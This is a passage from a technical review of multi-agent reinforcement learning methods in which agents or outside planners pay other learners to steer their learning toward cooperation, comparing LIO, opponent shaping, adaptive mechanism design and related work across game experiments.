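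A larger M doesn't necessarily solve the cost problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, M updates under the same payments make the effect of x on p₁ about M times as large, but player 2 also pays for M episodes. If it measures its gain only in the episode after the last update, the threshold for α stays about the same. To justify paying for all M episodes, player 2 would also have to count what it earns in the earlier episodes. This is the earlier calculation, in which a higher payment became worthwhile after about 100 episodes.

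Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, did plan over 500 updates, again with a payer outside the game, by treating the agents' whole learning process as one task. At each update, the payer sees the agents' current policies and chooses what to pay them. It learns by reinforcement learning, in simulations of how the agents learn, to maximize the outcome after the last update minus its total payments.

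The payer had to give the outcome a lot of weight for this to work. Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest weight that would bring two simulated learners within 0.01 of the best result in Stag Hunt. They settled on 20 for agents with an average learning rate of 1.0 and 70 for those with an average of 0.7. Their objective counts the final outcome only once, however long the agents would keep hunting together, so the large weight has much the same effect as a small α in LIO.

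Their results also show how much the learning rate matters. A strategy trained for the slower agents reached the target with them in 99% of runs, while the strategy trained for the faster agents gave them too little reward and succeeded in only 13%. The opposite mismatch was less serious, since the strategy for slower agents always worked on the faster ones but gave 8.2 in reward when 5.6 would have been enough. A third strategy, which inferred from the agents' updates whether they were slower or faster, succeeded in 87% of runs with the slower agents and 99% with the faster ones.

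In a grid-world version of Stag Hunt, Huang and colleagues trained a payer that saw only the agents' recent behaviour, not their policies. The payer led the agents to hunt the stag together instead of going after hares, even though their neural networks had thousands of parameters.

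## Naive and update-aware givers compared on the same tasks

Yang and colleagues found that LIO did better than learners with an ordinary gift action in two games, Escape Room and Cleanup. The reason is less clear, because LIO differs from those learners in more than its ability to look ahead to what happens after the recipient's next update.

### Escape Room

In Escape Room, each agent can be at a lever, at a door or at a starting point. An agent that goes to the door gets a reward of 10 and ends the episode, but only if enough other agents are pulling the lever. An agent gets −1 for pulling the lever, or for moving anywhere while too few agents are at the lever. If no agent gets out, the episode ends after five steps. The best total reward is 10 − 1 = 9 with two agents, one of them at the lever, and 10 − 2 = 8 with three agents, two of them at the lever. An agent that stays put gets no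 penalty, so it has no reason to pull the lever unless another agent gives it a reward of more than 1 for doing so.

Yang and colleagues built two kinds of naive giver for this game. One could add a gift of fixed size to any move, and the researchers used a size of 2 after trying 1.1, 1.5 and 2. The other could choose any amount up to 2. Both learned by policy gradient and lost whatever they gave. The researchers also added the same gift actions to LOLA.

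Over 20 runs, LIO agents came close to the best total reward with both two and three agents. Policy-gradient agents without gifts either stayed at the start or went straight to the door, and their total was negative. The naive givers sometimes solved the game, but their results, like LOLA's, varied widely from run to run.

Naive givers learn to stop giving, but their groups can still occasionally solve Escape Room. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma example, the reward a naive giver gave stayed above 1 for about 79 episodes before it fell too low to encourage cooperation. In Escape Room, a recipient could learn to pull the lever during a similar period and keep pulling it after the giving stops. Yang and colleagues point out that a recipient that learns this early may not go back to staying put, because it explores less and less.

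LIO agents at the lever received rewards for pulling it. Those at the door eventually received almost nothing, since rewarding them didn't benefit the others. A NeurIPS reviewer questioned this because the three-agent chart seemed to show both types receiving about the same reward for pulling the lever. The researchers replied that by episode 50,000 the reward to the agent at the door had dropped to about zero, while lever-pullers still received between 0.5 and 1. That is less than the penalty of 1 for pulling the lever.

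### One giver and one recipient

Yang and colleagues also made an asymmetric version in which agent 1 can only use the door and agent 2 can only use the lever. Agent 1 gets 10 for leaving and loses 1 at every step in which agent 2 doesn't pull the lever. Agent 2 loses 1 whenever it moves and can't earn anything from the environment. Agent 1 sees agent 2's action before choosing its own, so it can base its gift on what agent 2 does.

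| Giver | How it judges a gift | How it gives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | By its own reward in the same episode | Gift action, fixed size | Stayed at the giver's worst outcome |
| LOLA | By the predicted effect of one recipient update | Gift action, fixed size | Solved the game in 2 of 20 runs |
| Two-timescale giver | By its own reward after many recipient updates | Gift action, fixed size | Improved slowly |
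| One-episode LIO | By the predicted effect of one recipient update | Incentive function | Earned less than full LIO, with more variation |
| LIO | By its own reward in a new episode after one recipient update | Incentive function | Quickly came close to the best total of 9 |

LOLA's failures show that calculating the recipient's next update isn't enough. Yang and colleagues attribute these failures to the difficulty of shaping a recipient with rewards of a fixed size. They attribute LIO's success to its separate channel for giving rewards and to the new episode in which it measures the results.

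The one-episode version of LIO, described earlier, tests how much that fresh episode helps. It still differentiates through the recipient's update, so it can't show what differentiation contributes.

The two-timescale giver keeps its policy fixed for an epoch, which covers many of the recipient's episodes. It then plays some test episodes and learns only from their average environment reward. It doesn't calculate the recipient's updates or need to know how the recipient learns, so it is a naive giver with a longer return. It has the same actions as the policy-gradient giver that failed, which suggests that the longer return made the difference.

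The comparison is imperfect, though. The two-timescale giver's recipient was a tabular Q-learner, which stores a separate estimate for each action in each situation, while LIO's recipient used policy gradient, so the two givers' speeds aren't directly comparable. Yang and colleagues chose the Q-learner because it learns quickly, and a slower recipient would have made the epochs impractically long. The two-timescale giver also seems to have learned only from environment reward, in which case nothing in its training discouraged it from giving.

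### Cleanup

Yang and colleagues ran Cleanup with two agents on maps of 7 by 7 and 10 by 10 squares, with episodes of 50 steps and five runs per method. They made the dilemma harder by fixing the direction agents faced, so an agent could clean the river only by leaving the apples to the other agent. The agents learned by actor-critic instead of plain policy gradient.

LIO pairs collected significantly more apples than the actor-critic pairs or the inequity-averse agents described earlier. They nearly matched a centrally trained pair that maximised the joint reward. One LIO agent specialised in cleaning, and the other picked almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The actor-critic agents also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples.

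These totals show that the group did better, but not that the apple-picker had a net gain after subtracting the rewards it gave. An agent can pick at most one apple per step, or 50 in an episode. With a cap of 2 per step, it could give its partner up to 100. The game's small cost coefficient would have done little to stop it from giving away more than it collected.

The researchers also tested what the apple-picker had learned to reward. At intervals during training, they paired it with three scripted agents: one that cleaned, one that fired its cleaning beam but missed the waste, and one that moved around in the river without cleaning. At episodes 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000, it rewarded successful cleaning significantly more than missing. After 40,000 episodes, it was rewarding misses too.

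Yang and colleagues suggest that the LIO agent had forgotten the difference because its real partner by then always cleaned successfully. This fits how LIO learns, since the gain and the cost in its objective both depend only on rewards it gave during the episode. If the partner never misses, nothing in the objective holds the reward for a miss at zero, and that reward can drift as the network changes for other reasons. The researchers recommend keeping exploration high enough that the partner sometimes does the wrong thing.

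Later work suggests that this is a practical weakness. Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure (2025), in *Empirical Robustness Analysis of Learning to Incentivize Other Self-interested Agents*, tested LIO in Cleanup under a wider range of conditions. Its performance was sensitive to random starting positions and to whether the incentive function had helpful assumptions built in. When they froze the incentive functions after training and made the agents explore again, the payments didn't reliably keep the system stable. This would be expected if the payments had become accurate only for the behaviour of a partner that had already learned its job.

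### What the comparison isolates

Two of the differences between LIO and the naive givers concern what a payment is worth to the giver. LIO counts reward from after the recipient's update, and it is charged much less for paying. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how these interact. Suppose again that player 1 cooperates half the time and adjusts that probability directly with a step size of 0.01. The slope on player 2's payment for cooperation is then:

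| | Player 2 is charged in full | Player 2 pays nothing for giving |
|---|---|---|
| **Counts reward from the same episode** | −0.50 | 0 |
| **Counts reward from the episode after one update** | −0.48 | +0.02 |

Player 2 learns to pay more only if it both considers what happens after the update and gives for free. Either change alone leaves it with no reason to raise its payment. Yang and colleagues compared givers similar to a Player 2 with neither change with a giver close to a Player 2 with both. The numbers would differ in Escape Room, where the gain from cooperation is larger. LIO's separate optimiser for the cost term could also let the giver learn to pay more even where the cost exceeds the gain.

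Running the two missing combinations would show how much each change contributes. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Yang and colleagues asked for a similar experiment, a systematic test of different cost coefficients. The reviewer suspected that the agents might not divide into lever-pullers and winners if payments cost less. The researchers agreed that this test would be informative, but the paper reports only values that worked.

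The naive givers may also have been unable to reward the right action. A giver whose gifts can't depend on the recipient's action could fail however far ahead it looked. The appendix is ambiguous about whether the naive givers had this limitation in the symmetric Escape Room. According to its text, agents reveal their moves before the payments are computed, for both LIO and the naive givers. But its formula for the giver with variable gifts uses only that giver's own observation, and the giver with fixed gifts chooses its gift and its move together as one action.

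Even if the naive givers couldn't react to the current move, they could see where everyone was. If an agent went to the lever in step 1, they would still see it there in step 2 and could reward the move then. In Cleanup, the naive giver with variable gifts could see who had just fired a cleaning beam, as LIO could. In the asymmetric Escape Room, the naive giver saw the recipient's current action and still failed. So being unable to make gifts depend on actions probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

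The limits on gift size don't explain the difference either. LIO and the naive givers with variable gifts had the same limit, so none of them had to discover how large a useful gift is. The variable gifts were noisier than LIO's, however, because the giver added random variation to explore. With an average gift of about 1, the standard deviation was about 0.4.

LIO's access to the recipient's parameters can't be essential in Escape Room, since the decentralised version solved the game without it.

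Another reviewer asked for larger groups and more competing methods. Yang and colleagues added an Escape Room with five agents, three of them at the lever, and LIO reached the best total of 17. They compared LIO only indirectly with Social Influence, a method that rewards agents for affecting what others do. In published results on the original five-agent Cleanup, inequity-averse agents scored about 250 after 160 million steps, and Social Influence scored 200 after 300 million. LIO had beaten inequity-averse agents in the smaller game, so the researchers concluded that it also compares favourably with Social Influence. This is weak evidence, because a method that wins with two agents on a small map may not win with five on a large one.

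### When the recipient ends up worse off

Two LIO agents learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When one LIO agent was paired with an ordinary policy-gradient learner, the ordinary learner cooperated and the LIO agent defected. Their joint reward was close to −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation and −4 for mutual defection.

How the two share that −3 depends on the payment. The LIO agent gets 0 from the game and the recipient gets −3. If the LIO agent pays x for each act of cooperation and bears the full cost, it ends up with −x and the recipient with x − 3:

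| Payment | LIO agent | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| 1 | −1 | −2 |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 |

At a payment of 1, the recipient gets −2, the same as under mutual defection, and the LIO agent keeps the entire gain. The LIO agent also does as well as it would under mutual cooperation, so it has nothing to gain from cooperating. In the experiment, the cost coefficient was zero and payments could go up to 3, so the recipient may have received much more than this, but the joint reward doesn't show how much.

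A recipient can't learn to cooperate from payments below 1 in this game, but one that has already learned to cooperate may take a long time to stop. Suppose player 1 has the logistic policy from the first example and learns from exact gradients with a step size of 0.01. Player 2 always defects, and it stops paying once player 1 cooperates 99% of the time. Player 1 then needs about 10,800 updates to get back down to 50%, and for much of that time player 2 gets close to 0 per round and player 1 gets close to −3. If player 2 had stopped paying at 90%, the decline would have taken only about 1,300 updates.

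An update-aware giver can end up lowering its rewards and later raising them without planning to. With any positive cost coefficient, LIO starts to give less once player 1 cooperates so reliably that rewards barely change player 1's next update. Giving more becomes worthwhile again only once cooperation has declined enough for rewards to affect player 1's learning.

In the asymmetric Escape Room, when both agents were ordinary policy-gradient learners, agent 2 learned to stay put and got 0. When agent 1 was a LIO agent, agent 2 learned to pull the lever, and its average reward was below 0 even counting the payments. Yang and colleagues explain that the payments didn't have to stay above 1 throughout training, because agent 2 had been drawn towards the lever early on and later explored too little to change back. Agent 1 got almost the full 10, so it could easily have covered agent 2's loss.

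Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calls this exploitation. His measure compares a recipient's total reward, including rewards from other agents, with what it would have earned by learning independently. He then gave LIO agents an extra action for rejecting rewards from others. This could prevent exploitation, but it usually prevented cooperation as well. A recipient that rejects every reward also loses those that would have made cooperation worthwhile.

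### A longer horizon instead of differentiation

The two-timescale giver suggests that an agent can learn to shape others without differentiating through their updates, provided its return covers enough of those updates. Research on shaping through ordinary game moves supports this more strongly. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) treats a series of episodes as one larger game, in which each move is the choice of a policy for the next episode and the reward is that episode's return. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the larger game then credits a policy for its effect on the partner's later behaviour.

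*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) extended the approach to more complex games with SHAPER, a single network whose memory carries over from one episode to the next. SHAPER learns by evolution strategies, which try random changes to the network and favour those that raise the total return. According to the paper, this works better than policy gradients over long horizons.

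*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* applied the idea to language models in 2025. Both players were copies of a model with about two billion parameters. They played repeated games in trials of five episodes of 20 rounds each. The shaper's return covered the whole trial, and its prompt included a running count of the outcomes.

In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gave each player 3 per round, mutual defection gave each 1, and a lone defector got 4 while its partner got 0. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting and got 1 each. A shaper paired with an ordinary learner got 3.96, and its partner got 0.10. The shaper first cut back its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept its partner cooperating, and finally reduced it further. It also managed to exploit partners that started out less cooperative, but only after a longer period of cooperation.

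The partner kept cooperating even though defecting would have earned it more, possibly because of the slow unlearning described above. A model that almost always cooperates has few chances to learn what reward defecting would bring, and training may have ended before it learned this.

The same method could also help both players. In Stag Hunt, 90% of pairs of ordinary learners settled on hunting hare, and players averaged 1.30. With a shaper in the pair, both got about 3.96 by hunting stag. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper led its partner to mutual cooperation only after the researchers raised the shaper's own payoff for that outcome from 3 to 6.

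To check whether the shaper succeeded only because it had more information, the researchers gave an ordinary learner a count of the outcomes in the current episode. Both players still ended up defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But this count reset every episode, while the shaper's covered the whole trial. The shaper's learning rate was also ten times lower than its partner's in this game. A fairer control would be a learner that had the shaper's full record and learning rate but maximized its return over only one episode.

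In 2026, Lee and colleagues used a much longer horizon, training an update rule to maximise an agent's average return over lifetimes of up to 100 matches, with an update after each match. To improve the rule, they ran four lifetimes from the same starting policies, added random noise to the policy changes the rule produced, and reinforced the changes that led to better results than in the other three lifetimes. This method requires no derivatives through either player's learning, yet the rule's learned behaviour was consistent with shaping. Its cooperation with copies of itself is weaker evidence of self-interested shaping, because in those games the researchers trained it on the average of both players' returns.

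None of these shapers could send reward to their partners. They influenced them only through the moves they made in the game, so the experiments don't show that agents with a long horizon will learn to pay. By the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma calculation, if player 1 cooperates half the time, raising a payment slightly above 1 is worthwhile over K episodes only if

**β · (K − 1) > 1.**

Here β is how much one update raises player 1's probability of cooperating for each extra unit of reward given. β would have to be above 0.25 over five episodes, as in the language-model experiments, but only a little above 0.01 over 100 episodes.

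## An outside planner that pays the players

A planner outside the game adds to or subtracts from the reward each player learns from, based on what the players do, much as a government uses subsidies and fines. It aims to raise the players' total environment reward, whoever earns it, so it doesn't have to gain more than it gives, as a player rewarding another does. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) built such a planner in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, two years before LIO applied a similar calculation to rewards between players.

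### How the planner learns what to pay

Let V be the players' total environment reward, not counting what the planner pays or fines them. V depends on the players' parameters, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. It doesn't depend directly on the planner's parameters, φ, because the players' policies stay the same until their next update. A naive planner, which learns from V in the same episode, therefore has a gradient of exactly zero. If the planner is penalized for paying, it can only learn to pay less.

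Baumann and colleagues instead have the planner maximise the total after the players' next update:

1. Each player i adds its expected payment Pᵢ to its expected environment reward Vᵢ and takes a gradient step, θ̂ᵢ = θᵢ + β · ∇_θᵢ (Vᵢ + Pᵢ).
2. If the steps are small, the new total is approximately V(θ̂) ≈ V(θ) + Σᵢ (θ̂ᵢ − θᵢ)ᵀ · ∇_θᵢ V.
3. In this expression, only the payments Pᵢ depend on φ, so the planner's gradient is

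∇_φ V(θ̂) ≈ β · Σᵢ (∇_φ ∇_θᵢ Pᵢ)ᵀ · ∇_θᵢ V.

These are the same two factors as in LIO, except that the second measures the gain to all the players combined instead of to one giver. As with LIO, the gradient becomes zero if the players stop learning, so this planner also shapes the players' learning deliberately.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, the two players' rewards add up to −4 + p₁ + p₂. Suppose the planner pays player 1 an amount x for cooperating and y for defecting, and player 1 directly adjusts its probability of cooperating. The planner's slope is then β in x and −β in y. The slopes were twice as large when player 2 was the LIO giver, because player 2 counted the 2 it gained from player 1's cooperation and ignored the 1 that player 1 lost.

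The planner predicts the effect of an update with a linear approximation, as LOLA does, whereas LIO measures it in a new episode. In its basic form, the planner also needs the players' parameters and exact gradients. Baumann and colleagues derive and test a version that estimates the gradients from sampled play. They also derive a version that infers the players' policies from their actions, but left it for later work.

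### Three games, with the planner on and off

They tested the planner on pairs of learners with one parameter each, the logistic θ from the first example. In all three games, each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. Players started with a 25% chance of cooperating and played 4,000 episodes. The planner could add or subtract up to 3 per player. After training, the researchers switched it off and let the players learn for another 4,000 episodes. The last three columns show the probability that both players cooperate, averaged over ten runs:

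| Game | Lone defector gets | Lone cooperator gets | Without planner | With planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 0 | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.5 | 2 | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 0 | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

With the planner on, the games look alike. What happens afterwards depends on whether mutual cooperation is an equilibrium without payments.

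In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players unlearned cooperation without the planner, because cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 whatever the other does. They hadn't quite finished unlearning it after 4,000 episodes, since their total reward still averaged 2.60, compared with 2.02 for players that never had a planner.

In Stag Hunt, cooperating is the better choice once the partner cooperates more than half the time. Players that started out cooperating 25% of the time learned to defect without the planner, but the planner only had to get both of them past 50%. After that, the game's own rewards kept them cooperating, and mutual cooperation rose slightly after the planner was removed.

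Chicken is in between. A player does better by defecting if its partner cooperates more than two thirds of the time, so mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium. But the gain from defecting against a cooperator is only 0.5, half as much as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so players unlearn cooperation more slowly. The figure of 53.8% has a standard deviation of 29.4 percentage points across runs, and cooperation was probably still declining when it was measured. If training continued, one player would most likely end up defecting while the other cooperated. This would do little harm, because the pair would earn 5.5 in total instead of 6.

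### Why the payments shrink

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner first learned to reward cooperation. Later it stopped rewarding mutual cooperation and penalized defection instead, and the amount it handed out per round fell toward zero.

The cost term explains the switch. As before, only the gap between the payments for cooperation and defection matters, so a reward of 1.5 for cooperating works as well as a fine of 1.5 for defecting. Their costs differ, because the planner pays the reward only when the player cooperates and imposes the fine only when it defects:

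| Player cooperates | Average reward per round | Average fine per round |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of the time | 0.375 | 1.125 |
| 50% of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 99% of the time | 1.485 | 0.015 |

The planner transfers less in total by using rewards while cooperation is rare and fines once it is common. When everyone cooperates, it has no fines to impose, but it still has to keep the threat in place, as the results after switching it off show.

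The cost in the experiment was very small, with a coefficient of 0.0002. It was also based on each player's average net payment, so rewards and fines could offset each other. At 99% cooperation, a fine of 1.5 for defecting and a reward of about 0.015 for cooperating would cancel out and add nothing to the cost.

### Moving reward around, and learning from samples

Baumann and colleagues also tried a planner that could only redistribute, taking from one player exactly what it gave the other. In a third version, the planner could again add and remove reward but had to estimate its gradients from play. The table gives the probability of mutual cooperation, with the average amount of added reward per round in brackets:

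| Planner | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.7% (0.77) | 99.0% (0.41) | 99.1% (0.45) |
| Redistribution only | 91.4% (0.61) | 98.9% (0.31) | 69.2% (0.19) |
| Estimated gradients | 61.3% (3.31) | 52.2% (2.65) | 96.0% (4.89) |

The planner can make cooperation the best choice in all three games just by moving reward between the players. The researchers suggest that redistribution works badly in Stag Hunt because the planner would need to make mutual cooperation more attractive and mutual defection less so, which redistribution can't do. But changing the rewards when only one player cooperates is enough. Suppose the planner takes an amount z from a lone defector and gives it to the lone cooperator. If the partner defects, a player gains z by cooperating, and if the partner cooperates, it avoids losing z. Cooperating becomes better by z either way,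 so any z above 1 is enough in all three games. Once both players cooperate, no reward changes hands.

The problem more likely arose during learning. The 69.2% has a standard deviation of 45.3 points, which is what seven runs near 99% and three near zero would produce. In this Stag Hunt the total reward is 2 + 4p₁p₂, so an increase in one player's cooperation raises the total in proportion to how likely the other is to cooperate. If both players drift toward defection before the planner has learned to reward cooperation, its gradient almost vanishes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the total is 2 + 2p₁ + 2p₂, so each player's cooperation always adds 2. The standard planner may have avoided this problem because it can reward cooperation and penalize defection at once, creating a difference of up to 6 between them, while redistribution can create at most 3.

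With estimated gradients, the planner handed out at least four times as much reward as the standard planner and still got less cooperation. Estimated gradients did the least harm in Stag Hunt, presumably because roughly correct rewards are enough when players only have to get past a threshold.

The exact version also worked in a ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma. The method was much less reliable in a moving environment. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, tried it on the coin game described earlier, with neural-network players on a 3-by-3 grid. In five runs of 250,000 episodes, cooperation was somewhat higher than for selfish players, but it varied a lot and never became complete. In one run, a player did worse than it would have if both had grabbed every coin. Baumann suspects that the planner was rewarding players for picking up coins of any colour.

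### Promises that cost nothing to keep

The shrinking payments have a precedent in game theory. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) studies an outsider who can't change the rules of a game or fine anyone, but can credibly promise to pay players if particular outcomes occur. It assumes only that players avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better.

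In one example, two agents each choose between a fast service provider, worth 6 to a sole user, and a slow one, worth 4. If both choose the same provider, each gets half its value. An outside planner wants them to choose different ones, so it promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast provider is now the better choice for agent 1, and the slow one for agent 2, whatever the other agent does. They therefore choose different providers, and the planner pays nothing.

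The general result gives the lowest price of bringing about an outcome z:

**k(z) = Σᵢ (the most player i could gain by deviating from z alone).**

The price is zero exactly when z is an equilibrium. The price of mutual cooperation in Baumann and colleagues' games is 2 per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 in Chicken and 0 in Stag Hunt. Cooperation lasted without the planner only in Stag Hunt. In the other two games, the planner got its costs close to zero by using fines, which Monderer and Tennenholtz rule out. If it could only give rewards, it would have to keep paying to maintain cooperation.

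Unlike people, who can respond to a promise as soon as they hear it, a naive learner responds only to rewards it has received. In the service example, agent 1 would have to end up at the fast provider together with agent 2, and collect the 10, before the promise affected its learning. The planner may therefore have to pay while the players are learning, even if maintaining the outcome afterwards costs it nothing.

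### How much it costs to steer learners

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) worked out how large that cost can be in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*. Their planner knows the game, but it assumes only that the players learn with no regret in the long run, meaning that each player's average regret per round shrinks toward zero. Regret is the extra reward a player would have earned by playing the best single strategy throughout.

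In a game where players choose once per round and rewards are scaled between 0 and 1, the planner gives each player that follows the target equilibrium a small bonus b, plus 1 if another player deviates. The extra 1 protects players from each other's mistakes. In Stag Hunt, for instance, it would compensate anyone who hunts the stag alone. Following the target is then better than any alternative by at least b.

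A player with average regret r can therefore deviate in at most about a fraction r/b of the rounds. On average, the planner pays about b per round in bonuses and r/b in compensation, and the sum is smallest when b is the square root of r. For common algorithms, r shrinks like 1/√T over T rounds, so the average payment shrinks like T^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, the average payment is 0.1 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.01 over 100 million, so the total still grows from 1,000 to 1 million.

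No fixed total budget is enough for every game and every no-regret learner. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a game in which two players can coordinate on either of two equilibria. The players return to the equilibrium the planner doesn't want whenever it is still an equilibrium under the planner's payments. Each time the payments remove it, the players choose actions that cost the planner more than half a unit, so any fixed budget eventually runs out.

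This is consistent with the Stag Hunt result, where a temporary planner was enough. Baumann's players follow their gradient, which keeps them cooperating once they are past 50%. The players in the proof also have little regret, but they can stop cooperating. Whether a planner can stop paying depends on both how the players learn and which outcomes are equilibria.

In games with several moves, steering is harder if the planner sees only the moves players make, and not what they would have done in other situations. In that case, no fixed cap on payments per round works for every game. With a cap that grows over time, the guaranteed rate falls to T^(−1/8). In experiments, though, a cap of 8 or less was enough to bring the players to the exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds in most of the games tested. This planner never differentiates through the players' updates.

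### Planners in larger games

Yang, Wang and colleagues turned LIO into an outside planner called MetaGrad. Like LIO, it differentiates through the recipients' updates and measures the result in a new episode. They compared MetaGrad with naive planners that learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, using two versions of the Escape Room game. One had five agents, with two needed at the lever, and the other had ten agents, with five needed at the lever.

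After subtracting payments, the best possible totals are about 26 and 40, and MetaGrad reached both. A naive planner succeeded in only one of eight runs, and that run used the same random seed as the search for good settings. Yang, Wang and colleagues explain that a naive planner can learn only by luck. A payment in one episode has to change the agents' behaviour, and the planner has to make the same payment again by chance in a later episode that benefits from the change. Its learning algorithm then attributes the first payment's effect to the second.

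They also ran Baumann's method on a two-agent Escape Room. It learned more slowly than MetaGrad and was numerically unstable, so they stopped those runs after 6,000 episodes. One likely reason is that it relies on a prediction of the agents' next update and does not measure the payments' actual effects.

The naive planner did much better in a simulated economy, where agents gathered materials, traded them and built houses. The planner set tax rates for seven income brackets and shared out the revenue equally. Its objective was productivity multiplied by equality. MetaGrad still outperformed the naive planner and US federal tax rates, but the gap to the naive planner was smaller than in Escape Room or Cleanup. Agents in this economy earn something at any tax rate, so even a naive planner gets some feedback, whereas in Escape Room a payment below 1 changes nothing the planner can observe.

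One run in the economy also shows the limits of looking one update ahead. Early on, MetaGrad taxed skilled agents so heavily that incomes became nearly equal, which immediately raised its objective. The agents then learned that earning more wasn't worth the effort, and productivity collapsed, recovering only after MetaGrad lowered its taxes on high earners. A planner that considered the effects over the next several thousand updates would have had reason to avoid the collapse.

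### Changing the game without tracking the learners

*IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) drops the agents' updates from the calculation. Its planner stores what the agents do and uses the data to train its own estimates of each action's value to the agent and to the group. It adjusts the payments wherever the best action for the group isn't also the best for the agent. The planner differentiates through a learning update to its own estimates, and it doesn't need to know the agents' parameters or learning algorithms.

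In repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, the payments made cooperating better than defecting whatever the other player did. IQ-Flow also solved both Escape Room games, with totals of 28 and 45 before subtracting payments. Guresti and colleagues could not reproduce MetaGrad's success with ten agents. In their version, it did about as badly as having no planner, so the original result may depend on implementation details.

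In two-player Cleanup, IQ-Flow performed as well as agents that shared a single reward, but its performance became erratic late in training. The researchers kept it stable by restarting the agents from scratch every 1,000 episodes. They found that MetaGrad gave needless rewards to the agent picking apples, while IQ-Flow rewarded mainly the cleaner.

They then froze a trained IQ-Flow planner and gave it new agents. The new agents learned much faster and did better than agents that each received the group's total reward, which is the obvious way to remove a dilemma without training a planner. By contrast, LIO's frozen incentive functions did not reliably keep agents cooperating. A payment rule that makes cooperation the best choice for any self-interested agent should work with new agents more reliably than one fitted to a particular partner's next update.

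### Treating the whole learning process as one episode

Like the long-horizon shapers described earlier, a planner doesn't need to differentiate through the learner's updates if its return covers enough of them. In *MERMAIDE* (Banerjee, Phade and colleagues, 2023), one planner episode covers a learner's entire training, from its first random choices to its final policy. The learner chooses repeatedly among several options. The planner receives a reward of 1 each time the learner picks the option the planner prefers, and loses a fixed amount each time it changes the learner's rewards. If an early change gives the learner a lasting preference for that option, the planner's return for the same episode includes the resulting gains.

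Such a planner has to work with learners it hasn't encountered before. Banerjee and colleagues gave their planner a network that predicts the learner's next choice, and trained it on many different learners so that it could adapt to a new one after at most one practice episode. The planner did better than versions with only one of these two features. Its performance still depended on how much the new learner explored and how pessimistic the learner was about uncertain options.

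The planner by Huang and colleagues, described earlier, trains only in simulation and gets a single run with the real agents, whose updates depend only on their current policies and rewards. Zhang's guarantees don't cover all such agents, because a learner generally must use its whole history to keep regret low.

Several papers from 2026 focus on what the planner doesn't know about the players' preferences. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026), the planner publicly commits to a rule that maps actions to rewards or penalties, and infers the players' hidden costs from how they respond. The average shortfall from the best rule shrinks toward zero. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026), the planner sets new incentives at the start of each "season", using noisy records of the players' actions in earlier ones. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent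 Systems* (2026) considers one payer and many independent recipients, such as a ride-sharing platform and its passengers. The payer anticipates the best plan each recipient could make under the incentives, which is where learning should lead, and doesn't model the learning process itself.

*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) considers teams that already share a goal and replaces the planner's gradient with a search. A language model writes several candidate programs for giving agents extra reward. The method trains a team on each valid program and scores the team on the original task, ignoring the extra reward. The language model then uses the results to write the next batch. The scores reflect a program's full effect on what agents learn, including effects that take thousands of updates to appear, but every candidate requires a complete training run.

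## Payments set by fixed rules, announced offers and contracts

A planner has to learn what to pay. Alternatively, before training starts, a programmer can write a payment rule into every agent's code, or the agents can bind themselves to payments. The giver's learning algorithm then doesn't have to discover that paying is worthwhile, which naive givers failed to do. These payments still change what recipients learn, though most would be just as large if the recipients learned nothing.

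### A fixed token

MATE (Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange), by Phan and colleagues, has agents exchange tokens after each move, each worth the same reward x. Altmann and colleagues calculate the resulting payoffs for a Prisoner's Dilemma with original payoffs R, P, T and S. Two cooperators each get R + 2x instead of R, a lone cooperator gets S + x instead of S, a lone defector gets T − x instead of T, and two defectors still get P.

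Cooperating is at least as good as defecting against a cooperator if R + 2x ≥ T − x, and against a defector if S + x ≥ P. Both are true if

**x ≥ max{P − S, (T − R)/3}.**

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, T, R, P and S are 0, −1, −2 and −3. The first term is 1 and the second is one third, so the token must be worth at least 1. At exactly 1, an agent facing a defector does equally well by cooperating or defecting. A token of 0.5 turns the game into a kind of Stag Hunt, where cooperating earns more than defecting only if the partner cooperates more than half the time.

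MATE's tokens are not zero-sum. With x = 1, two cooperators get 1 each instead of −1, without taking reward from any other agent. The agents don't choose whether to send tokens, and a partner that had stopped learning would get the same ones. MATE makes cooperation immediately better than defection, so ordinary learning leads the agents to cooperate.

The rule's weakness is that x stays fixed. If every payoff in the game were four times as large, the token would have to be worth 4. With a token of 1, cooperating with a cooperator would give −4 + 2 = −2 and defecting against one would give 0 − 1 = −1, so agents would learn to defect again.

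### DRIVE: exchanging reward differences

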